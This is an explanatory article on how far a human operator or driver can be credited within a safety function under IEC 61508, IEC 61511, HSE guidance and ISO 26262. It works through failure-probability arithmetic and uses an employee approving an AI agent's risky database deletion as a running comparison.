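# Can a human fallback be counted as part of a safety function?

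## Safety functions, integrity levels and the person at the end of the chain

A human fallback is a person whom a system relies on to act when it cannot handle a situation itself. For example, if fuel from a pipeline fills a depot tank past the level where the transfer should have stopped, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator has to close a valve before the tank overflows. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how depot operators work out how much room the tank has left, check that the right tank is filling, watch the level and end the transfer. The same people also answer the alarms. Chambers writes that before the Buncefield depot explosion of 2005, tank filling relied on operators for both control and protection, and that sites later added an electromechanical layer to back them up.

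Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with access to files, accounts and tools, is clearing out a company's old storage. It reaches a command that would delete a database with no backup, stops, and sends an employee a request for approval.

In both cases, somebody will want to list the person as a safeguard. A safety argument, the documented case that a system's risk is acceptably low, includes failure rates for its safeguards. For example, a valve might fail to close one time in a hundred, and a sensor might fail one time in a thousand. The amount of risk reduction that may be claimed for a safeguard is called its credit. How much credit, if any, may be claimed for the person?

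### Functional safety and its standards

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines functional safety as the safety that active systems achieve in response to hazardous situations, specifically where those systems rely at least partly on electrical, electronic or programmable electronic technology. This includes a sensor that trips a pump but not a dike that holds spilled fuel, because the dike is passive. Lundteigen puts alarm response procedures and the people who follow them, such as the operator at the tank, under organisational safety, which complements the technical measures.

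IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is the generic standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers a safety system from hazard analysis through design, testing and operation to scrapping. Manufacturers certify their products against it, and committees base industry-specific standards on it. One of these is IEC 61511, for the process industry, which plant owners and engineering companies use when they combine certified products into a working system. The tank falls under IEC 61511. IEC 61508 includes a short note that a person can form part of a safety-related system, though the standard does not treat human-factor requirements in detail. The next section covers how far this allows an operator to be counted.

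ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that the standard deals only with hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It covers a brake controller that computes the wrong force, but a separate standard covers a controller that works as designed on a road the design doesn't suit. ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. One of the three factors that determine the grade is controllability, the driver's ability to avoid the harm.

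IEC 61508 applies less directly to the AI agent, because the standard is mainly about harm to people and the environment, and losing a database is not that kind of harm. But its scope clause also allows engineers to use it where a failure would have serious economic consequences, and the arithmetic below is the same for a deleted database as for a fire.

### From a demand to a number

A safety function is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event, according to the standard definition that Schneider Electric reproduces in a product glossary. At the tank, the event is an overflow, and the function is to stop the inflow before the level reaches the rim. An operator who is very good at stopping the inflow gets no credit for protection against a leaking pipe joint, because that is a different event and needs its own function.

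A demand is an occasion on which the function is needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function fails on such an occasion, and it links the frequency of demands to the frequency of harm:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of demands × PFD

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a PFD of 0.005, which may fail at most once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, the hazardous event happens once in 200 years. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, which is 200 here.

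For equipment, the PFD comes from a failure rate and a test interval. Suppose a shut-off valve develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of λ per year, and a technician tests it every T years. Just after a test the valve works. The chance that it has since failed unnoticed grows roughly in proportion to time, up to about λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the average is half of that:

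average PFD = λ × T / 2

With one hidden failure in 50 years and a yearly test, this gives 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Directly under this formula, Chambers suggests, with a question mark, that the PFD of an operator is approximately the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.

The failure probabilities of safeguards can be multiplied if a fault in one leaves the others intact. In another of Lundteigen's examples, excess pressure would occur in a tank once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the safeguards together must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. One function with a PFD of 0.0005 would be enough, as would a function with a PFD of 0.01 combined with a second, different safeguard that fails at most 5% of the time. A person could serve as that second safeguard only if they were shown to fail on no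 more than one demand in twenty.

IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek (2026) gives the bands from the 2010 edition, and the risk reduction factors follow from the PFDs.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
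| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of exactly 0.1, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 10, lies just outside SIL 1. The lowest PFD that anyone may claim for a single safety-related system is 0.00001.

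The PFD column applies to low-demand functions, which on average face less than one demand a year. A function that faces one or more a year is in high-demand mode, and one that runs all the time as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces the IEC's explanation, gives furnace burner control and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as examples of continuous mode. The last column gives a frequency per hour because a dangerous failure of such a control leads to a hazard without a separate demand, unless something else intervenes.

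How much protection the same person provides depends heavily on the demand mode. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sends its overseer fifty requests a day and that one request a month is for an action that would do real harm. Only the harmful requests count as demands, and there are twelve a year, which puts the approval step in high-demand mode. If the overseer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, harm occurs 1.2 times a year, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is some fourteen times the ceiling of the SIL 1 band. If a person with the same error probability protects a tank that faces one real demand in ten years, the tank overflows once a century.

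### Failures with a rate, failures by design, and people

A function needs more than a PFD of 0.005 to qualify as SIL 2. It must also meet that level's requirements for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools, because, as Lundteigen points out, the PFD leaves out some types of failure.

Whether the calculation leaves out a failure depends on the failure's cause. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, sets out the distinction in IEC 61508 between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because the hardware degrades, as when a seal wears out. Over many valves and many years, such failures have a rate, which is the λ in the formula above. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, such as a wrong specification, a programming error or a valve installed the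 wrong way round. It recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs, and only a change to the design, the procedure or the documentation removes it. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committee behind the standards decided to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones.

The standard still addresses systematic failures. According to the IEC text, their probability cannot in general be quantified, but a manufacturer can claim the target PFD anyway if the function meets all the requirements of the standard. The PFD claimed for a certified function therefore rests partly on a calculation and partly on compliance with rules about how to design and build it.

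Human error doesn't fit neatly into either category. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach that Lundteigen and Rausand describe, counts operational errors, such as leaving a detector in bypass, as systematic. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability calculations, counts errors under stress and omissions in routine work as random, but lack of training, poor ergonomics and faulty procedures as systematic. Its definition of random failure, which IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces, lists lack of attention, stress and tiredness as sources. Yet Wiggins (2024), in *Human Factors in Functional Safety Assessment*, treats stress and fatigue as causes of systematic failure. This is partly because Wiggins has tired designers in mind as much as tired operators, but some of the disagreement is real. If an operator misses an alarm at four in the morning at the end of a double shift, the lapse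 looks random because nobody could have predicted it on that particular night. It also looks systematic, because the roster that caused the tiredness repeats every week and only a new roster will remove it. If the lapse is treated as random, it belongs in the PFD. If it is treated as systematic, it is left out of the calculation, and the argument has to include evidence that somebody has dealt with the roster.

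*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, distinguishes equipment failure, which has a rate per year, from human failure in a task, which has a probability per event. A level gauge can fail at any time, but if someone reliably checks it before each transfer, only failures during filling matter. If the gauge fails dangerously once in ten years and the tank is filling for a tenth of the year, the relevant rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year. This reduction does not apply to the person who controls the filling, because the task exists only while the tank is filling. An operator who carries out 100 transfers a year and overfills the tank once in 10,000 transfers also contributes 0.01 per year, whether a transfer takes one hour or ten.

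Operators also have no close equivalent of the yearly valve test. Chambers notes that anyone who estimates human reliability has difficulty establishing that an operator still performs as well as the original estimate assumed.

### The fallback chain

A complete protection layer, in Chambers's shorthand, must "detect – think – do". When the layer includes a person, it helps to divide these steps further. The system detects the situation and alerts the person, who notices the alert, diagnoses the problem, decides what to do and acts. The final element, the device that physically or electronically carries out the action, then brings the process to a safe state. Each step can fail, and later sections discuss the questions these steps raise.

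| Link | At the tank | With the AI agent | Question that attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The gauge reads high | The agent classes the deletion as irreversible | In what share of hazardous situations does the system call at all (its trigger coverage)? |
| Alert | The alarm sounds | The request reaches a screen | Does the alert depend on the equipment that caused the trouble? |
| Notice | The operator picks it out from other alarms | The employee opens it among other requests | How much of the time available is left? |
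| Diagnose | The operator works out which tank it is, and why | The employee works out what the command would delete | How likely is a misreading, and how often do overseers of agents miss the danger? |
| Decide | The operator chooses to stop the transfer | The employee refuses | How likely is the wrong choice under stress or out of habit? |
| Act | The operator gives the command to close | The employee clicks "refuse" | Does the action still come in time? |
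| Final element | The valve closes | The software blocks the deletion | How much does equipment failure add to the person's own? |
| Safe state | The inflow has stopped | The agent waits, and the database is intact | Is this state harmless, and for how long can the system stay in it? |

For a driver, ISO 26262 covers the four human links, from noticing to acting, with the single controllability rating.

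An HEP covers at most those same four links. The other four belong to equipment and software and are easy to overlook. Chambers, a member of the group that assessed the risk studies of British fuel storage sites after Buncefield, criticises analysts for considering only the operator and not the equipment the operator uses. He also found that claims for operator checks often covered only the detection of the hazard and left out the action that should follow. In both cases the analyst has used a figure for part of the chain as the PFD of the whole.

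## The operator inside an IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 safety function

The note in Part 1 of IEC 61508 that allows a person to be part of a safety-related system refers to the definition of that term in Part 4, the standard's glossary. Part 4 defines such a system as one that carries out the required safety functions and achieves the necessary integrity, either alone or together with other measures. In an early draft of the glossary, IEC (1997) gave two examples of how a person can be part of the system. The person may act on information from a programmable device, as when a depot operator sees an alarm on a screen and goes out to turn a valve by hand. Or the person may act through a programmable device, as when the operator presses a button and the control system closes the valve.

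Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* reprints an even broader IEC answer, which defines a safety-related system as everything needed to carry out a safety function, including the human elements. If the inflow to a tank stops only when an operator acts, the operator is part of the system that has to meet the target.

IEC 61508 sets few specific requirements for an operator's role in a safety function. According to another IEC answer, in Omron's *In What Ways Do I Need To Consider The Impact*, engineers have to consider human factors when they identify hazards and design the safety-related system. For protection systems, the IEC lists human actions that cause demands on the system, failures to respond to alarms when a response would have reduced those demands, and mistakes in testing and maintenance. In this list, an operator who responds to an alarm reduces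 demands on the protection system but is not part of it.

The position makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the level in a tank runs too high once a year and the operator misses one alarm in ten. If an automatic trip with a PFD of 0.01 backs up the operator, and the two fail independently, the tank overflows 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. The operator's error probability then only affects how often the trip has to work. If only the operator can close the valve, the tank overflows at least once in ten years, and the operator's error probability is probably the largest part of the function's own PFD.

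The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will not settle how to rate an operator. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, the IEC committee kept the note about persons nearly word for word. It limited the requirements on human factors to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise referred engineers to outside guidance. The draft also extends the standard to some classes of AI software. This could matter for an agent that has to recognise a hazard before it calls anyone, but it doesn't help engineers rate the operator who responds.

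One change in the IEC's 2025 draft glossary is to the definition of human error. In 1997, it was defined as an action or inaction that produced an unintended result. The draft defines it as a discrepancy between what the person did or omitted and what the person intended or the task required. Suppose an employee approves the deletion of a database against instructions, and a forgotten backup later saves the data. The approval is an error under the draft definition but would hardly count under the 1997 one, because it had no unintended result.

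### What IEC 61511 adds

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, requires more. It centers on the safety instrumented system (SIS), which consists of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. The logic solver is the part that determines the response, such as a controller that closes a valve when a sensor reads high. A safety instrumented function is a function that an SIS carries out.

The 2004 edition has a note on human action under the definition of the SIS. Derbyshire reproduces it in *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 component*, a set of slides from the consultancy Det Norske Veritas (DNV). Under the note, when human action is part of an SIS, engineers must specify the availability and reliability of the operator's action in the safety requirements and include them in the performance calculations. The note refers to Part 2 of the standard for guidance.

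An operator's availability and reliability are separate quantities. The operator is available if somebody is at the panel when the alarm sounds, and reliable if that person then does the right thing. Suppose nobody is at the panel for half an hour in every twelve-hour shift, so that about 4% of alarms sound with nobody there. If an operator who is present fails 5% of the time, the human part of the function fails with probability 1 − 0.958 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09 per demand. SIL 1 requires a PFD below 0.1 for the whole function, which leaves only about 0.01 for the sensor, the alarm and the valve combined.

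This note is a weak place for such a requirement, even though it contains the word "must", because under the drafting rules that ISO and the IEC share, notes explain a text and don't impose obligations. The IEC has also revised the standard since 2004. The set that IEC (2026) now sells contains Part 1 from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, and Parts 2 and 3 from 2016.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the clearest statement on the current edition of IEC 61511. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which inspectors of major-hazard sites use, says the standard allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system (SIS). HSE explains that this refers to cases where the operator takes the appropriate action after an alarm.

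### HSE's two classes of alarm

The HSE guidance covers alarms that a site relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident. The alarm function has to include the sensors, the device that sounds or displays the alarm, the operator's response, the elements the operator controls, and the equipment that connects them. This is nearly the whole fallback chain from the previous section. HSE divides these functions into two classes.

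| | Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Safety instrumented alarm function |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.1 or more | below 0.1 |
| Risk reduction factor | up to 10 | more than 10 |
| HSE treats it as | a low integrity instrumented safety function | a safety instrumented system |
| Good practice that applies | HSE's own guidance on low integrity functions, and the alarm standard IEC 62682 | IEC 61511 and IEC 62682 |

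Both classes count as "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones.

The class of the alarm and operator depends on how much risk reduction the site claims for them. If the site needs a factor of 10, it can run them as a low integrity function. If it needs a factor of 12, the chain becomes a safety instrumented system, and the site has to show that the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together reach SIL 1. That is considerable extra work for a little more credit, so sites have a reason to claim a factor of exactly 10.

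HSE's guidance does not specify what reliability to assign to the operator. HSE excludes human reliability assessment, the methods for estimating such figures, on the grounds that they need experts to apply them and are subject to user error. An inspector who meets a claim of 0.05 can therefore check the sensor and the valve against IEC 61511, but has no benchmark in the guidance for the operator.

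The guidance also leaves out operator mistakes that would start the accident. At a depot, the same person may control the filling and respond to the high-level alarm, but the guidance covers only the alarm response. A filling mistake creates a demand, and the analyst has to count it as one.

### The refinery tool

UKPIA, a British refinery-industry association, had earlier tried to set out what makes an operator good enough for SIL 1. It drew up minimum requirements for tank overfill protection and turned them into a self-assessment tool. Embrey and Henderson reviewed the draft tool and reported in *An Independent Evaluation of the UK Process Industry Gap Analysis Tool* (2012) that it mixed general good practice in process safety with factors that affect how an operator responds to an alarm. They therefore split it in two, and the part about alarms became the Gap Analysis Tool, a spreadsheet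 of yes/no questions.

The tool starts with preconditions, most of which restrict the operator's task. The operator must be able to start the safety function with a single response at a control panel, such as pressing a button. The site must have decided on the action in advance. The operator must not need to ask anyone what the alarm means or how to respond, or to make any further diagnosis that depends on knowing how the process works.

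The tool slightly relaxes the single-action rule by allowing an operator to choose among up to five alternatives, such as closing an inlet valve or diverting the flow. In that case the site should, where feasible, put a checklist at the panel showing which action each condition requires.

The remaining questions follow the signal from the sensor to the valve.

| Stage | What the tool examines | One of its questions |
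|---|---|---|
| Sensor and alarm | Compliance with IEC 61511 | Is the sensor separate from the ordinary control system? |
| Detection | Whether somebody is there and can pick out the alarm | Is there cover for tea, meal and toilet breaks? |
| Response | Knowledge of the tank's status, time, ease of deciding, controls, willingness to act | Would operators act even at a large cost to production? |
| Confirmation | Feedback that the action has worked | Does another reading, such as flow, confirm it? |
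| Final element | Compliance with IEC 61511 | Is the valve, with its push button, separate from the ordinary control system? |

A final group of questions covers the function from end to end, including whether it meets the SIL 1 target as a whole.

Embrey and Henderson checked the content of the questions in workshops at two refineries. The participants at one were process safety specialists and panel operators with more than 20 years of experience. At the other, they were a human factors specialist and two panel operators, with 17 and 20 years. Neither group could name a missing factor. This is decent evidence that the list is complete, but it can't show how often an operator who meets every condition will still fail.

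Embrey and Henderson state that the tool contains no explicit process for turning scores into a PFD. A "yes" to every question describes the best conditions, and a site with some "no" answers may still fall within the SIL 1 range. A score, whether full or partial, therefore doesn't establish whether the PFD is below 0.1. Embrey and Henderson tried building error probabilities from experienced operators' own judgements, but the results were inconsistent. They concluded that somebody would have to collect field data.

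They suggested collecting the data from training simulators and plant control systems. In a simulator, researchers could vary the time available or the quality of the information and count the failures. Control systems already record alarms and responses, and one of the two refineries had used its records to calculate the share of responses made within an acceptable time. These records cover real operation, but they don't easily capture the conditions in which a response succeeded or failed.

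A site that scores its operator with the tool makes much the same argument as a manufacturer who claims a target PFD by meeting all the requirements of IEC 61508. But the tool's questions are not linked to SIL 1 in the way that the requirements in IEC 61508 are linked to the manufacturer's claim.

Embrey and Henderson do not discuss why a plant would use an operator who meets these preconditions instead of automating the action. If the action is fixed, takes one press of a button and needs no diagnosis, a relay could do it. A plant might still prefer a person because a false trip is expensive and a person may notice that an alarm is false. But the tool requires operators who feel no inhibition about responding, however much production is lost, and who don't seek confirmation first. A person who meets these conditions adds little judgement to the function, so the tool comes closest to justifying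 SIL 1 for the operators who would be easiest to replace with automation.

The preconditions are hard to meet for an employee who oversees an AI agent. The action is simple, since clicking "refuse" blocks the deletion. But an operator learns from a high-level alarm that the tank is too full, whereas the employee has to judge whether the deletion is dangerous by finding out what the database contains, who uses it and whether a copy exists. The tool rules out that kind of diagnosis. The company could replace the diagnosis with a rule, such as refusing every deletion without a backup, but software could apply that rule too.

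### Derbyshire's objection

In slides replying to Embrey and Henderson, Derbyshire raises an objection about definitions. An SIS can perform a safety function, but so can another protective device, such as a relief valve, or other means of risk reduction. IEC 61511 assigns SILs only to the functions of an SIS, and an SIS consists of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. An operator who hears an alarm and decides to close a valve takes the place of the logic solver. Derbyshire concludes that neither IEC 61511 nor any other functional safety standard lets a person replace any of the three elements.

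On this view, the operator's response belongs with the other means of risk reduction. An analyst may count it in a layer of protection analysis, which credits safeguards one by one, if it is sufficiently independent of the other safeguards. People may still repair detected faults in an SIS, receive notice that it has acted, and bypass it for maintenance, but they take no part in the safety function itself. Derbyshire feared that the refinery tool would give the industry a false sense of security, and recommended that the 61508 Association send UKPIA a letter of disapproval.

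Derbyshire has a good case on the use of the term SIL. According to the notes to the 2010 definition, reproduced in Fowler (2022), *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, a SIL is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component. Strictly, there is no such thing as a SIL 1 valve, only a valve that is good enough for use in a SIL 1 function. An operator can't be a "SIL 1 component" either, though Embrey and Henderson use the phrase in their title. The mistake does limited damage to the tool, because its end-to-end questions are about whether the whole function reaches SIL 1.

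The broader claim, that no standard lets a person be part of a safety function, is much weaker. Derbyshire reproduces the 2004 note, which includes the operator's reliability in the SIS performance calculations. If operators never took part in an SIS function, the note would have little to apply to. It might refer to repairs, since these calculations include the time someone needs to fix a detected fault. Derbyshire also shows a 2012 draft that changes "human action" to "human interaction", which fits this narrower reading better. But the rest of the draft note still requires engineers to include the reliability of "the operator action" in their calculations.

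Other texts also allow a person to be part of a safety function. In the IEC's 1997 example, a person receives information from a device and performs a safety action based on it, which Derbyshire says no standard allows. Fowler, writing about the 2010 edition, states that human operators can by definition form part of a safety-related system. Ten years before the dispute, *Operator Actions Within a Safety Instrumented Function* (2002), a paper from the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, counted the operator as part of the entire safety function, together with the alarm, the final element and the support systems. HSE's guidance, last updated in 2020, describes and accepts the case that Derbyshire excludes. British inspectors apply HSE's reading, but HSE doesn't write IEC 61511, so its reading doesn't settle what the committee meant.

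exida, a consultancy that assesses safety equipment, takes a position in between. A client asked about a function in which an experienced operator presses a button, a controller suitable for SIL 3 receives the signal, and either of two valves can stop the flow. The consultant answered that this is not a safety instrumented function, because a human being starts it, and that no SIL applies. But an analyst can still calculate a PFD for the equipment, add the operator's contribution, and claim the resulting risk reduction.

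The three views may give the same risk reduction factor, but they attach different requirements to it. A failure probability of 0.05 gives a factor of 20 whether the analyst calls the operator part of an SIS, part of an operator-initiated function, or another means of risk reduction. Under HSE's approach, if the claim is above 10, IEC 61511 applies to the whole chain, including the sensor and the alarm. Derbyshire's classification is meant to be stricter, but it takes the alarm function out of the SIS and sets no limit on the credit for what remains. HSE's reading is safer on this point because, under Derbyshire's, a site could claim a factor of 20 for an alarm that never had to meet SIS requirements, unless an analyst caps the credit at 10.

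### Ceilings used in practice

HSE has published figures for operators in *Control systems*, an older technical document for assessing safety reports, but not in the guidance on alarm functions. *Control systems* counts an operator as part of the safety-related system if the operator has to act. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. A PFD of 0.01 at best may be achievable if the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors and reviews these arrangements.

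Both figures are conventions rather than measurements, and the document gives no data for either. It describes several parts of IEC 61508 as still in draft, so it must be more than two decades old. Analysts can use the figures as an upper limit on what to claim, but a site that relies on 0.01 needs its own evidence.

With the typical figure of 0.1 for the operator, the function cannot meet SIL 1, because failures of the sensor, alarm or valve add to that figure. Even the best figure is not low enough for SIL 2, which requires a PFD below 0.01 for the whole function. A function that depends on an operator's response can claim SIL 1 at most, and only if the operator is considerably better than typical.

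*Control systems* can seem to contradict this. Where a site claims a PFD better than 0.1, HSE regards the alarm system, including the operator, as a safety-related system that needs SIL 1 or SIL 2. The two passages are consistent only if SIL 2 describes the quality of the alarm equipment. Better equipment adds less to the total probability of failure, but that total can't fall below the operator's own probability of failure.

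HSE's summary of EEMUA 191, the alarm guide of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, also refers to SIL 1 or 2. For safety-related alarms, the guide recommends an alarm system that is independent of the process control system, unless that system is also safety-related. Each alarm should stand out from the others, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. The written response should be simple, obvious and invariant, and the site should state and verify the workload and performance it claims for its operators. Requiring an invariant response is stricter than the refinery tool, which allows five alternatives, although a checklist that ties each condition to one action comes close to meeting the requirement.

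EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, *Alarm Systems*, 2024), carries less weight than a standard. In a presentation, IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' institution, points out that the guide contains no mandatory requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. A site can comply with IEC 62682, because that standard does contain requirements.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for the basic process control system, which runs the plant from day to day, unless they build it to the requirements for an SIS. HSE's older document refers to "control systems (including the operator)", and on that reading the limit also covers operators who work through the ordinary control system. The limit matches the upper limit of HSE's low integrity class. The same document also does not allow anyone to assume that such a system fails less often than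 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years.

Setting a reliability target for an operator doesn't make the operator able to meet it. Fowler warns that designers usually divide the required failure rates among safety functions somewhat arbitrarily at first, and need to review the division once they know the physical design. Otherwise they may assign a human operator a failure rate too low for any person to achieve. Suppose a risk study finds that the depot must reduce risk by a factor of 200, and the automatic trip provides a factor of 10. The depot still needs a further factor of 20, but that need isn't evidence that the operator can provide it.

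### The emergency stop

Machinery rules allow less credit for the operator than IEC 61511 does. Under the EU's Machinery Directive and ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop backs up other safeguards but can't replace them. A power saw, for example, needs its guard even if an emergency stop button is within easy reach. Designers still set a reliability target for the emergency stop's circuit, but they can't justify a weaker guard by the likelihood that the operator will press the button.

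The difference makes sense given what detects the hazard in each case. At the tank, a sensor measures the level and an alarm alerts the operator, who has one known action to take. The person beside the saw gets no alarm and has to see the danger, understand it and reach the button, often in less time than the injury takes to happen.

An AI agent's interface can contain both arrangements. The request for approval resembles the tank alarm, because software identifies the risky step and alerts the employee. A stop button that the employee can press at any time resembles the one on the saw. By the reasoning of the machinery rules, a company should provide the button but shouldn't treat it as a reason to remove or weaken any other safeguard.

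## How ISO 26262 counts the driver

Under ISO 26262, if most drivers could cope with a fault, the car manufacturer can develop the part concerned to less demanding requirements. A saw manufacturer can't similarly fit a weaker guard on the grounds that the operator will probably reach the emergency stop. The car manufacturer may also count the driver a second time, by relying on the driver's actions in the safety design.

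### The driver in the hazard rating

Under Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), before engineers design any safeguards, they rate the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazardous event that could result from a malfunction of the item (the system under development). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often, or for how much of the time, vehicles are in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Highway driving is E4. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is the chance that the driver or somebody else involved avoids the harm by acting in time.

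Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), whose company builds electric motors that sit inside a car's wheels, give an example in *Agonising over ASILs*. If the motor on one side delivers the wrong torque, the car begins to turn by itself, much as it would in a gust of side wind, and the driver has to steer back. If analysts rate this event S3 and E4, the highest classes for severity and exposure, the ASIL depends on how many drivers would manage the correction.

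| Class | Description | Share of drivers or others who can usually avoid the harm | ASIL at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | routine actions are enough | none |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to below 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | below 90% | D |

The percentages come from Annex B of Part 3, an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes its wording for C2, under which 90% or more of drivers or other traffic participants "are usually able to avoid harm". The section on human error covers how to establish such a percentage, for example with the usual test on 20 drivers.

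Schildbach gives a shortcut for finding the ASIL by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, or if any of the three is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. Each step down in the controllability class therefore lowers the ASIL by one level. Schildbach also reports target rates for random hardware failures of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for both C and B. For a hazard rated ASIL D, moving from C3 to C2 thus allows the hardware to fail ten times as often. Moving from C2 to C1 keeps the same target and eases only other requirements.

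Expressed as a failure probability, like the depot operator's, C2 means at most 0.1 and C1 at most 0.01, which match HSE's typical and best figures. But the automotive figures describe a population of drivers. If 5% of drivers can't correct the motor fault, they may be the same 5% every time, perhaps because they are frail or inexperienced. The number of accidents across all cars would be the same as if each driver had a 5% chance of failing, but those drivers would get almost no protection.

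According to ISO, analysts making the rating also assume that the driver is not tired, holds a licence and obeys the law, although they have to consider foreseeable misuse such as driving too close to the car in front. The rating therefore leaves out the driver's tiredness, whereas somebody had to account for the depot operator's double shift in either the PFD or the roster.

Ellims and Monkhouse argue that controllability is the only one of the three ratings that developers can influence much, since severity and exposure mostly follow from the situation. Although developers can't train the driver, they can choose what the driver has to do. Steering against a sideways pull is close to a reflex. In 89 test runs with injected motor faults, reaction times stayed within the half second that Ellims and Monkhouse take as the limit for a reflex. Shifting a moving car into neutral takes thought,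 and they cite evidence that many drivers in an emergency brake too weakly or not at all. Controllability may therefore be rated C1 for one fault and C3 for another, even with the same driver.

For the wheel motor, they set the limit on unintended turning at the point where the car just reaches the edge of its lane. How a manufacturer keeps the fault below such a limit affects the rating, because clause 6.4.1.2 requires analysts to rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms. A motor too weak to push the car out of its lane improves controllability, but software that detects and cuts excess torque does not, because it is a safety mechanism. The software can be counted only later, as a means of meeting the ASIL. A separate system such as electronic stability control may count in the rating if the manufacturer shows that it is available and independent of the item.

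### The driver in the safety concept

Each hazardous event with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, for instance that the motor must not steer the car out of its lane. Engineers then write a functional safety concept, which sets out how the item will meet its goals. The driver can appear again in this concept.

Clause 7.4.2.7 applies wherever engineers assume that the driver or somebody else must act for a safety goal to hold. The concept then has to specify those actions and "the adequate means and controls available to the driver or other persons".

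Clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to specify, where applicable, any warnings needed to shorten the time at risk or to make the vehicle easier for the driver to control. Clause 6.4.4.4 requires them to identify the assumptions behind the ASIL, which, according to a note, include assumed actions of the driver, and to validate them on the integrated item. Clause 7.4.4.1 calls for evidence that the concept as a whole can avoid or mitigate the hazards. Early evidence can come from simulations or expert judgement, but the final safety validation can't rely on concept studies alone.

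For the wheel motor, the concept would therefore state that the driver steers back, that the steering still works normally during the fault, and what warning, if any, the driver gets. Somebody would then have to test this with people in a real car.

None of these clauses sets a failure probability for the driver. A requirement on hardware or software inherits the ASIL of its safety goal, whereas the driver's action only has to be specified and validated. By contrast, the 2004 note in IEC 61511 included the operator's availability and reliability in the performance calculation.

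### One response, two credits

Because the driver can appear both in the rating and in the concept, an engineer can use one response twice. With the wheel motor, it could happen like this:

1. Analysts rate the fault S3 and E4. If drivers could do little about it, it would be C3 and ASIL D, with a hardware target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.
2. They find that 95% of drivers would steer back. The fault becomes C2 and ASIL C, and the target rises to 10⁻⁷ per hour.
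3. The finished electronics turn out to fail dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour, ten times too often.
4. An engineer points out that drivers correct 95% of these failures. Only 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour get through, which is below the target.

The last step counts the driver a second time, since the target was only that lenient because drivers steer back. If we assume for simplicity that every uncorrected failure causes harm, electronics that met the target would cause harm 10⁻⁷ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. At the actual failure rate, harm occurs 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or ten times as often. Multiplying by the driver's 0.05 twice would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and underestimate the harm by a factor of 20.

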